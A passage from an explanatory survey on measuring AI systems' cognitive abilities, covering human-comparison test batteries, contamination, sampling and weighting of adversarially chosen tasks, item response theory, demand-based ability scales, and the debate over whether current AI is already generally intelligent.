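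The human comparison is rough because only nine people took each text version of the matrices. They averaged 43.0% when they chose from a list of answers, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 56%. GPT-5 scored 54.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.0%, so we can't be sure that either beats a typical person. Grok 4 Fast scored 69.0%, so it probably does.

The models' scores also depended on details that shouldn't matter much. Claude fell from 56.0% to 38.5% when it had to write the answer itself, while GPT-5 rose from 54.0% to 60.5%. In three identical runs of the easier picture version of the spatial test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been almost useless as a measure of its ability.

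Models reached the human range most often on card sorting, but they had scored well below it in an earlier study, *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025). In that study, six open models sorted 27% to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for typical adults, and they didn't improve as they saw more cards under the same rule. Those models were older, and the researchers prevented them from reasoning before each answer because people taking the test have to respond quickly.

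### CogGym and resemblance to people

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give the same answers as people. It uses 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly about common sense. In a typical experiment, people read about a bad outcome and rate how much each character is to blame. There is no correct rating, so the researchers can only compare a model's ratings with those of the people who took part.

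The original experiments used many different software packages. An AI agent converted each experiment to a common format, and a researcher compared the result with the original and asked for corrections. This took about an hour per experiment. Each converted file then produced both a web page for human participants and a prompt for models, so the two groups got closely matched instructions and questions. Fifty models released between April 2024 and April 2026 each answered every question ten times, except for questions they could not handle.

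The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers. It runs from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Suppose people give three characters average blame ratings of 20, 50 and 80, and a model gives them 40, 55 and 70. The model's R² is 1, because its ratings rise by 15 points each time people's rise by 30, even though it spreads the blame more evenly. A model that reversed people's ratings would also get 1, because the correlation is squared. The researchers therefore used a second measure, the difference between the full range of human answers and the range that a model predicts, where 0 is a perfect match.

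| | Text | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, R² | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| People, R² | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best model, difference in distributions | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| People, difference in distributions | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The researchers could calculate the figures for people in 179 of the experiments. They randomly split each experiment's participants in half, compared the two halves, and adjusted the result to estimate the reliability of the whole group.

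A new group of people may agree less well with the original participants than two halves of the original group agree with each other. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new people, whose average answers matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² on the same experiments was 0.62. This comparison is fairer than the one in the table and shows a smaller gap. Noisy data or faulty conversion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

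Larger models matched people better. Among the open models, newer ones were not reliably closer to people on text or images after accounting for size. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on physical reasoning, such as predicting how objects will move, with an R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. But its results varied widely within every topic, sometimes between experiments from the same paper, so knowing that an experiment tests physical reasoning is a poor guide to how the model will do on it.

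The researchers also report that models' resemblance to people has improved much more slowly than their scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding. They suggest that developers can train a model more easily when a program can check its answers, as in mathematics. That explanation is plausible, but R² and the percentage of correct answers are different scales, so a steeper line on one doesn't by itself mean faster progress.

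Wu and colleagues think better reasoning does not explain why models differ from people, because they looked for experiments on which people do nearly as well as possible. Only 11 of the 258 experiments (4%) came with accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. These results count against the explanation, but they cover few of the experiments, and nobody can say which answer is better on questions about blame or moral permission.

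### CogBattery and shared effects with different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave text versions of 13 well-known psychological tests to 54 open models and compared the results with published human data. The study examined the errors as well as the direction of each effect.

In the 2-back test, letters appear one at a time and the test-taker reports whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at the wrong distance. Both people and models report a match more often for lures than for ordinary non-matching letters. But the models reported a match for 33% of the ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people, so checking only the lure effect could make the models' mistakes seem more human-like than they are.

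The pattern is similar on the Stroop test, in which the test-taker has to name a colour while ignoring a word that may name a different one. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, and the models' fell from 93% to 56%. The models often answered with the word instead of the colour. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the average drop was much closer to the human one, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial models, which the researchers didn't test.

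In another of the 13 tests, people study a list of words and later judge whether particular words were on it. They often wrongly accept a word that is related to those on the list. Without a warning, people accepted 77% of these related words and models accepted 45%. By this measure, the models performed better than people but less like them.

Models were also worse than people at reporting confidence. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the chance that the correct one had the higher confidence rating was about 71% for people and 57% for models, where uninformative ratings would give 50%. But the probabilities that 48 of the models assigned to the possible answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's ratings did, so these models had usable information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence didn't reflect.

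### How the tests got into the collections

None of these collections is strictly a broad sample, because nobody listed the possible tasks and chose from the list by a fixed rule. The experiments in CogGym came from more than 30 laboratories that specialise in computer models of human thought. These laboratories probably contributed more experiments that suit such models than randomly chosen psychologists would have. CogGym's software also can't yet run experiments in which each step depends on the participant's previous answer, which excludes card sorting and repeated bargaining games.

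The average counts every experiment equally, so a paper with ten experiments affects it ten times as much as a paper with one. Experiments from the same laboratory may also share a style. If so, 258 experiments from about 30 laboratories contain less information than 258 unrelated ones would.

Wu and colleagues describe their collection as a modest start and plan to add experiments from more laboratories and new papers. That will broaden the collection if the new laboratories study different things. They also suggest adding topics on which they expect models to differ most from people. This adversarial selection would lower the average R² even if no model had changed. They could avoid the problem by reporting those experiments separately.

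The researchers chose experiments by topic and by how well people do on them, and they report no rule for removing experiments on which models matched people. Unlike the selection of the 160 tasks, then, this selection didn't automatically produce a gap between models and people. A laboratory might still have preferred to contribute an experiment that it had seen models fail.

What a collection of experiments represents also depends on why they were designed. Psychologists often create unusual situations to isolate one mechanism. The Stroop test makes words and colours conflict to measure how well someone can suppress a habit, but people rarely meet this conflict when they read. Egon Brunswik would have objected to treating performance on such a test as typical of daily life. Other experiments became famous because they expose human mistakes, such as falsely recognising words. A set of these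 tests would underestimate how well people usually think.

Intelligence tests also select against tasks that nearly every adult can do, such as following a ball under ten cups. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at differences between people, and scores on these tasks hardly vary, so test designers have little reason to include them. But an AI system might lack the abilities they require. *A Definition of AGI* reduces the problem by adding many questions that are simple for people, such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete.

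Scores on the performance tests aren't presented as estimates of everyday performance. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. DeepMind's researchers want evaluators to test systems on real work as well, and say that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance on that work. Until then, evaluators can use a system's profile more reliably to suggest why it failed at a job than to predict whether it will fail.

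### Experiments that models may have read about

Psychologists publish their materials and results, and language models are trained on published text. A person taking the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test for the first time doesn't know that the rule will change, but a model trained on descriptions of the test may identify it and predict the change.

To check for this problem, Wu and colleagues showed models the materials from 175 experiments and asked for the titles of the papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them (17%) and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5 (3%). Neither model matched people significantly better on the experiments whose titles it came closer to naming. This is only partly reassuring, because a model could have learned an experiment's usual result without remembering the paper's title. But such learning would normally make a model look more like people, so it could make the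 reported gap between models and people smaller than the true one, but it can't easily explain why there is a gap.

The danger is greater with performance tests, because familiarity can produce a high score that the evaluator mistakes for ability. DeepMind keeps its tests private to reduce this risk. Haznitrama and colleagues wrote a program that generates new text matrices, but took their picture puzzles from an existing public collection. Hou and colleagues did not check for contamination, which they list as a limitation. New or private items solve only part of the problem, because a model can still recognise the kind of test, as Gemini 3 did with the ARC colour code.

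### When a human test measures something else in a machine

In the digit span test, a person hears or sees a series of digits and repeats it from memory. Adults manage about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The models in De Langis and colleagues' study could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly. But a model's prompt still contains the digits when it answers, so the forward test measures copying. Hou and colleagues therefore don't treat their own digit results as estimates of memory capacity.

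A less obvious problem with betting tests is that a model's preference for a label can look like a lack of insight into its own accuracy. In CogBattery, models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. A person who understands the game should bet more when she feels surer. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, including one that got 87% of its classifications right. In a follow-up with 51 models, the researchers labelled the two bets A and B and then swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for, so the test had mostly measured their preference for a letter.

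The spatial test raises the same question, because the models' prompts included a record of all their previous moves, which people taking the original test have to remember. Haznitrama and colleagues reply that working memory includes both holding information and using it to choose the next step, and that their version still tests the second part. When they gave people the record too, people's average score rose from 0.900 to 0.981, so most of their errors without it came from having to remember their moves. The adapted test fairly compares how people and models use a record, but calling the result "working memory" would claim too much.

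De Langis and colleagues accept that any single adapted experiment is weak evidence, since the result may come from the task, the materials or the wording. In one test, models had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours. Their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to between 40% and 60% when the neighbours called for a different response. The models may have been unable to ignore the other letters, or they may have had trouble finding the middle one. A control condition could check for the second problem. To rely less on any single result, the researchers use several different experiments for each ability and give each one in 30 wordings and formats.

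Even that assumes that tests grouped under one ability in humans also measure a single ability in a machine. Psychologists group human tests partly by which scores rise and fall together across people, and the same grouping may not hold across models. Hou and colleagues tested this with their 13 tests, which came from five groups, including working memory and cognitive control.

They left out one family of models at a time, such as all the versions of one company's series. Using the remaining families, they learned to predict a model's score on each test from its general performance on the other 12. Then they added the model's results on the other tests in the same group as predictors. If "cognitive control" is a real ability in these models, a model's results on two tests of it should help predict its result on the third.

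The extra information reduced the prediction error by only 3%, and the true effect could plausibly range from a 6% increase in error to a 6% reduction. The researchers also tried all 600,600 ways of dividing the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes, and 14.6% of these arbitrary groupings did at least as well as the psychological one.

Hou and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the psychological groups are no better than random ones. To check whether their method could detect a real pattern, they simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups were about as distinct as in one human sample. In 97 of the sets, no more than 5% of random groupings did as well as the true one. But only 26 sets showed a clear improvement in prediction, so that part of the test could easily have missed a real pattern. Among 345 people who took five of the tests, scores within a group were more closely related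 than scores from different groups. This was not true of the models, but the difference between people and models could be due to chance.

For both DeepMind's ten faculties and the ten abilities from CHC theory, it is not yet known whether an AI model's results on one test of an ability predict its results on other tests of the same ability. A model that does badly on two tests of executive function may do well on a third, and a single percentile for the faculty would not show this. An evaluator can report that the models in CogBattery got 56% of the conflicting Stroop items right without assuming anything about how their abilities are organised. To report that the models have poor cognitive control, she would first need evidence that they also do badly on other tests of it.

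## Combining hard cases and broad samples in one evaluation

Even a large collection of cognitive tests can miss a weakness, and a random sample of tasks will usually miss one that rarely causes failures. A search for failures can find such a weakness quickly but can't show how common it is. An evaluator who wants to know what a system gets wrong and how often therefore needs to search for failures, test a random sample of tasks, and have a way to combine the results.

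### Finding and counting rare failures

Suppose a system fails 1 task in every 1,000 in a very large universe. For a random sample of n tasks,

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 100 tasks the chance is about 10%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 tasks.

A sample without failures is weak evidence that the system never fails. If an evaluator sees no failures in n tasks, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n, which is 3% for a sample of 100. At that rate, a system that handled 10,000 tasks a day would fail on 300 of them.

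Estimating the failure rate takes even more tests than finding one failure. A sample of 3,000 tasks would contain three failures on average. If it contained exactly three, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.3%.

A tester who suspects that an AI system loses track of hidden objects might find a failure within 20 tasks. But he chose those tasks because he expected the system to fail them, so if it fails ten, he can't conclude that it fails half of all tasks. The weakness might affect one task in ten or one in 100,000.

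An evaluator who knows of a weakness can estimate how often it causes failures by defining a category of tasks that test it, such as "problems in which an object moves at least five times while out of sight". He then draws 50,000 tasks at random from all the tasks the evaluation is meant to cover and counts how many fit the category, without running the system on any of them. If 100 fit, and the system fails 50 of those, the weakness causes failures on about 0.1% of all tasks. He has run the system 100 times instead of 50,000. This doesn't help with weaknesses he hasn't thought of, so he still needs to test the system on a random sample of the other tasks.

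### Weighting tasks by their chance of selection

Suppose an evaluator has a bank of 1,000 single-question tasks. She suspects that 100 will be hard, because earlier systems failed them, and treats the other 900 as ordinary. She draws 50 at random from each group. The system she is testing gets 96% of the sampled ordinary tasks right and 30% of the sampled hard ones.

If she pools the 100 results, the system scores 63%. This underestimates its score on the whole bank, because hard tasks make up half of her sample but only a tenth of the bank. To correct this, she divides each result by the task's chance of selection. An ordinary task had a 50 in 900 chance, or 1 in 18, so each one she tested counts as 18 tasks. A hard task had a 1 in 2 chance, so each one counts as 2.

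| Group | In the bank | Tested | Correct | Each result counts for | Estimated correct in the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 50 | 48 | 18 | 864 |
| Suspected hard | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 63 | | 894 |

The weighted mean is 89.4%. The weights keep this estimate unbiased even if she was wrong about which tasks are hard.

She also learns more than she would from 100 tasks drawn at random from the whole bank. That draw would include only about ten of the hard tasks, so her estimate of the system's score on them would have a standard error of about 14 points. Testing 50 hard tasks reduces it to about 5. The standard error of her estimate for the whole bank is also slightly lower, at about 2.5 points instead of 2.9.

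An evaluator can put tasks in the hard group because the system being tested failed them in a trial run. But she then has to run them again and use the new results, since some of the original failures may have been bad luck.

Hernández-Orallo suggests a similar method for exercises of different kinds. In his example, an evaluator sorts 300 exercises into five clusters by their features and tests the system on ten from each. The smallest cluster has 20 exercises and the largest has 110, so the evaluator weights the results by cluster size.

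### Why undocumented searches can't be reweighted

The weights work because the evaluator knows how many tasks are in each group and drew from each group at random. Someone who publishes 100 tasks after a month of looking for failures usually doesn't know how many similar tasks exist or what chance each had of being found.

Suppose a system scores 10% on those 100 tasks and 96% on everything else. Its overall average is 95.8% if tasks like those make up 0.2% of the universe of tasks, but 78.8% if they make up 20%, and the published results are consistent with either average.

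A log of every attempt helps correct for the selection of hard questions, but it isn't enough on its own. Humanity's Last Exam counted how often contributors' questions got past the screening models. That count doesn't show what proportion of expert questions the models would fail, because contributors wrote whatever questions they liked and could revise them. AFLite's selection is easier to correct for because it filters a fixed set of items by a written rule.

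A published set of failures can still suggest a category of tasks. An evaluator can then count how many tasks in a defined set belong to that category and test AI systems on new examples of it.

### Placing tasks and systems on one scale

Weighting corrects the mix of tasks within one bank, but it can't make scores from two banks comparable if one bank contains harder tasks. To compare those scores, an evaluator needs to place both the tasks and the systems on a single difficulty scale.

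Psychologists build such scales with item response theory. A common version of its formula, which Hernández-Orallo sets out, is

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The number a determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability near that difficulty, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. For a problem with ten cups, c is 0.1. If a is 1, a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 55% chance of success. The chance is 89% if ability is two units higher and 21% if it is two units lower.

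Statisticians estimate these numbers together from the results of many test-takers. Afterwards, test-takers can get comparable scores even if they take different items. Failing a very hard item lowers a system's score only slightly, because the formula already gave it a low chance of success. Items far above or below the limit of what a test-taker can do give little information, since the result is almost certain in advance. Adaptive tests therefore give a harder item after a success and an easier one after a failure, so that most items are close to that limit.

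The formula fits badly when different tasks are hard for people and for machines, as is often the case with adversarially selected tasks. In the cups example, adults do far better than the system, although the system does better than adults on many other tasks. A single ability scale can't fit both results, because it would have to give adults much more ability than the system to fit the first and do the opposite to fit the second. An evaluator could use several abilities instead of one, or report the cups results separately, but she shouldn't hide the conflict by averaging the results.

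### Generality as consistency across difficulty

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues proposed a measure of generality that starts from a difficulty scale. They plot a system's success rate against difficulty. If s(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, then

capability C = the area under the curve, ∫ s(h) dh

spread = √(2M − C²), where M = ∫ h × s(h) dh

generality = 1 ÷ spread

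A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of zero and infinite generality. The spread grows when the system fails easy tasks or solves hard ones. In the following table, difficulty runs from 0 to 10.

| System | Success from 0 to 5 | Success from 5 to 10 | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| B | 90% | 10% | 5 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
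| C | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

All three have the same capability and would average 50% on a test with equally many tasks at every difficulty. But a user can predict which tasks A will get right, whereas C might fail the easiest task or solve the hardest.

The researchers tried the measure on puzzles that ask the test-taker to continue a series of letters. They rated each puzzle's difficulty by how complicated its rule is. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. They solved some difficult series that followed such steps and failed easy series that followed other patterns.

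This measure captures breadth only indirectly. A system that can't do one kind of task will fail some easy examples of it, which increases the spread. But if the bank contains only mazes, a system can get a perfect generality score without being able to do anything else.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator ranks tasks by how many people fail them or by how many AI systems do. The cups are among the easiest tasks for people, so a system that fails them looks less general on a scale based on human results. They may be among the hardest for AI systems, in which case the same system looks more general on a scale based on AI results. The human scale makes more sense for comparing AI systems with people.

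### Rating what each question demands

Item response theory estimates difficulty from test results. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model read each question and rate what it requires. They wanted scales that would stay the same when new AI systems appeared, because difficulty estimates based on AI results can change with the set of systems tested.

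The researchers used 18 scales to rate the demands of each question. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a description and three example questions for each level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 can meet a demand at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers also recorded how hard it was to guess the answer to each question.

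The time scale helps identify questions that are hard only because they are long. A tester could combine ten easy additions into one question and require all ten answers to be right. A system that gets 95% of single additions right would pass only about 60% of these questions (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), even though they require no more skill at arithmetic.

GPT-4o rated every question. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and discussed the larger disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. That is reassuring, although people outside the research team might agree with GPT-4o less.

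An example from Zhou and colleagues casts doubt on their rule of thumb. In a classic test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which under the rule should mean that one person in 1,000 can do it. But most children can do it by about age five. The levels may therefore be useful for ranking demands even if they don't match the stated proportions of people.

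#### From ratings to abilities

The researchers tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. For each scale, they fitted a curve to each model's success rate at each level, using only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

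That model got 62% of the natural-science questions right. If the researchers added hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. An ability score therefore depends much less than an average on how many hard questions a test contains. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the published version of this research, notes that a single model can score above 90% on low-demand reasoning tests and below 15% on high-demand ones.

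Adding questions because a system failed them affects its score differently from adding more questions from a difficult level. Suppose a system solves 80 of 100 randomly chosen questions at level 3. If a tester then adds 100 more level-3 questions, chosen because the system failed them, its success rate at that level drops to 40%, and its ability score drops too. A difficulty scale can't correct for this selection, so the tester still needs to record how questions were chosen within each level.

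The researchers' own collection is also partly selected by AI failure, because they included a benchmark only if models at about the level of GPT-4 scored under 75% on it. They then drew up to 500 questions at random from each task and removed those that seemed faulty or hard to grade. The collection covers some demands well but has few questions for others, with only about 300 usable for measuring understanding of other minds.

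Removing many questions with similar demands left 6,179, which gave nearly the same ability profiles as the full set. *Scales++* (2025) also uses ratings of questions' demands to choose smaller test sets.

#### Predicting success on new tasks

If a question requires logical reasoning at level 4 and a system has an ability of 2 on that scale, the system will probably fail, even if its other abilities are high. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each AI system to make such predictions more precise, using the demand ratings and the system's results on other questions.

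They compared this predictor with a version of Llama fine-tuned to read a question and predict whether the system would get it right, and with a predictor that used numbers representing the words in the question. Each predictor's score is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the system got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The average scores give more weight to stronger systems.

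| Questions used to test the predictor | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The demand ratings have little or no advantage on familiar tasks but a clearer one on new benchmarks, which matter more for predicting how a system will do outside the test. The predicted chances of success were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

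Even so, a score of 0.747 means that the predictor ranks about one pair in four incorrectly. It did worse on the strongest system, OpenAI's o1, where its score fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, which is consistent with o1 getting 84% of the collection right. Much stronger systems have appeared since, so an evaluator would need harder questions, and probably more levels, to use the method on them.

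Microsoft reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% "accuracy" for models including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint gives similar prediction scores for those two models, 0.882 and 0.870. If Microsoft's figure is the same measure, it applies to new questions from familiar tasks and doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right. On new benchmarks, the scores were 0.826 and 0.818.

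### Searching for tasks that a theory gets wrong

An evaluator who searches only for failures may keep finding the same weakness. In *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem*, Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026) searched for tasks on which their current model of human behaviour was most likely to be wrong. Like AI evaluators, they had to choose between random and adversarial tasks.

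In their experiment, people saw a sequence of two symbols, like the results of coin tosses, and tried to predict the next one 50 times. A hidden process that switched between two states produced the sequence. Four numbers defined each version of the task, namely the chance of leaving each state and the chance of a particular symbol in each state. The researchers chose versions like this:

1. One hundred people did a simple version, in which earlier results gave no clue to the next one beyond how common each symbol was.
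2. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these people's predictions.
3. They searched the possible versions for the one on which the network did worst compared with an ideal learner, a program that worked out the hidden process almost as well as possible.
4. One hundred new people did that version. The researchers retrained the network on all the results so far and went back to step 3.

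The comparison with an ideal learner kept the search away from impossible tasks. No learner can predict a fair coin better than chance, so the ideal learner has no advantage on that task and the search would not favor it. ARC-AGI also rules out impossible tasks, by requiring that people be able to solve each one.

The search chose five versions. In one, the symbols nearly always alternated, and another had long stable periods with occasional switches. People did better on these versions than the network had, which suggests that people used strategies the network had not yet learned. By the fifth version, the search was choosing near copies of earlier ones.

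For comparison, the researchers drew eight versions at random, had 100 people do each one, and trained other networks on ten different sets of five versions. In total, 1,400 people took part, including those who did the starting version. The researchers measured how well each network predicted people's choices on versions it had not trained on, and recorded its worst result. The network trained on adversarial versions had a better worst result than the networks trained on random ones, at every size of training set.

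This comparison probably favours the adversarial method. The randomly trained networks were tested on unseen versions that included the five the search had picked for being hard to predict. The adversarially trained network had already learned from those five and was tested mainly on random versions. In a separate check, it also matched people's choices more closely on two new sequences, despite having a third less training data than the comparison network. But that check used only two sequences, which the researchers chose partly by hand.

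The main result is also about the worst case, so the researchers would still need a random sample of versions to find out how well a network predicts people on a typical one. Godara and colleagues add that their adversarial versions tended to be so regular that extra participants often supplied little new information. They suggest making future searches favour variety.

An AI evaluator could adapt this method by using a predictor like the one built from demand ratings to find tasks that people solve but the system fails, despite a prediction that it would succeed. The cups might be one of these tasks, since they require little knowledge or reasoning. If the system unexpectedly fails them, the ratings may have left out something that matters. The evaluator would learn very little from a predicted failure on an Olympiad problem.

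### An evaluation plan

An evaluator who wants to know how well a system does on 2,000 text-based cognitive tasks, all weighted equally, could proceed as follows.

1. She fixes the list, the weights and the scoring rules before she runs the system, and has the demands of every task rated.
2. She draws 200 tasks at random, writes ten new items for each and collects a human baseline on them.
3. A separate team searches for weaknesses, with a limit of 1,000 attempts, and logs every one. The team concentrates on tasks that people can do and that the predictor expects the system to do.
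4. The team writes a definition of each weakness it suspects. The evaluator counts how many of the 2,000 tasks fit the definition.
5. She draws tasks at random from that group, writes new items with control conditions, and gives them to the system and to people.
6. She combines the results, weighting each group by its share of the 2,000 tasks.

Suppose the search finds that the system loses track of things that change location, and 80 of the 2,000 tasks require this. The evaluator tests 40 of the 80, and the system averages 35%. Her original random sample contained eight tasks of this kind, which she replaces with the larger draw. The system averages 91% on the other 192. Its weighted average is then

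(1,920 × 91% + 80 × 35%) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 88.8%

She should report at least these figures. The separate scores for tasks with changes of location let readers apply their own weights.

| Figure | Imaginary result |
|---|---|
| System's weighted average, with 95% range | 88.8% (about 87% to 91%) |
| People's weighted average | 84% |
| Scores on tasks with changes of location | System 35%, people 93% |
| Share of the task universe with this weakness | 4% (80 of 2,000 tasks) |
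| System's score in the control conditions | 38% with different wording, 90% with notes |
| System's success by highest demand | 97% at level 1, 94% at level 2, 83% at level 3 |
| Size of the search | 1,000 attempts on 60 kinds of problem |
| Tasks outside the group on which the system scored below 50% | 0 of 192 |

The range assumes that the system's scores on the other tasks typically lie about 12 points from their average. The control conditions suggest that the system understands the descriptions but can't keep track of the changes without writing them down.

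The zero in the last row doesn't rule out other weaknesses. Because the sample covered only 192 of the 1,920 tasks, there could still be nearly 30 on which the system would score below 50%. The evaluator should report that limit as well, because both the search and the sample may have missed those tasks.

If a new version of the system scores 90% on the tasks that the old one failed, the evaluator should draw a new random sample and search again for hard cases before calling the new version more general, since it may have weaknesses that the old one didn't.

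## How task selection shapes the dispute over whether AI is already general

Most people who argue about whether AI is already general have only examples to go on, not a combined evaluation. One side lists what AI systems have achieved, the other lists what those systems get wrong, and both usually pick their examples after seeing the results.

### The case that general AI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models are generally intelligent. The essay appeared in *Nature* in February. Its four authors work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science.

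The argument quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* starts from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. On this view, any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but some cases are clear, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

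Erika Johnson, who summarised the essay for the University of California, describes its three tiers of evidence.

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people have made.

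Chen and colleagues conclude that the best models have reached the first two tiers. They answer critics who point to particular failures by asking whether we would deny a person general intelligence for the same reason. They compare language models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories and susceptibility to illusions. Models need far more data than children do, but Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't count against the ability they end up with, since a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who reached the same level in a year. They also argue that a machine shouldn't have to do every cognitive task, since no person can.

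This weakens any argument that relies on a single failure. A system that failed only the cups task would still pass 49 of the two testers' 50 tasks, or 98%, which most people would call "almost all".

### A selection of successes

"Almost all" is a claim about a proportion, and a list of achievements can't establish one. Suppose human cognitive work consists of 1,000 tasks. One system does 950 of them well and another does 600. Either system could have a list of fifty impressive successes, and both lists might include olympiad mathematics, doctoral-level science and good conversation.

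The tiers are a list of this kind, not a broad sample. They name accomplishments that we find impressive in people.

Chen and colleagues accept that no single test is decisive and say that evidence accumulates. But it accumulates slowly when the tests are similar. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists five benchmarks that researchers often use to judge whether a model is general. Two contain mathematics problems, one programming problems, and two academic questions. A model could therefore score highest on all five without being able to keep track of a ball hidden under a cup.

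They also argue that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. We do, but we already know a lot about people. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also follow the ball and remember yesterday's conversation, so the medal is evidence about tasks she hasn't been tested on. The same inference is much less safe for a machine. In the ratings by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

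Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a similar point about IQ tests. People who solve the puzzles in these tests may also have wider abilities, but this doesn't show that AI systems that solve them do too. They also reject the opposite inference, from a few bizarre failures to a lack of general intelligence, because they expect even very capable systems to make mistakes that few people would make.

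A broader sample of tasks can give a very different impression from a list of medals. In the same month as the *Nature* essay, *AI GameStore* reported that typical players far outperformed the best models on most of its hundred games. Games are only one part of cognition, so this result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues. But a claim about almost all cognitive tasks needs evidence from broad samples of the other parts too.

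### Replies about tasks

The philosopher Daniel Story objected in a comment on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues change the set of tasks partway through their essay. They start with the cognitive tasks people can do, but later dismiss the demand that AI have a body as bias in favour of humans, even though some of those tasks involve movement or handling objects. Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a body because we would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to us by radio, and because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence.

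Excluding tasks that require movement could be reasonable, but it changes the result. Suppose a system can do 76 of the 80 tasks that don't need a body and none of the 20 that do. It scores 95% on the narrower set and 76% on the full one. Someone who chooses the set after seeing these scores can report whichever they prefer.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that benchmarks test narrow skills and that developers train models on them or on similar material, so high scores may be poor evidence of how a system handles unfamiliar situations. This objection is sound for many benchmark scores, but their economic evidence is weaker. They cite studies from 2023 to show that AI can reliably do only a small part of most jobs, but those studies are older than the models in dispute. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity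 by at most 0.66% over ten years, but productivity could grow slowly even if AI is capable, because companies can be slow to use it.

A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* gives a more specific example. Law professors have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The contributor thinks this is because models learn from written decisions, while judges also act on reasons they don't write down. If so, a test made from published cases would miss part of a judge's work.

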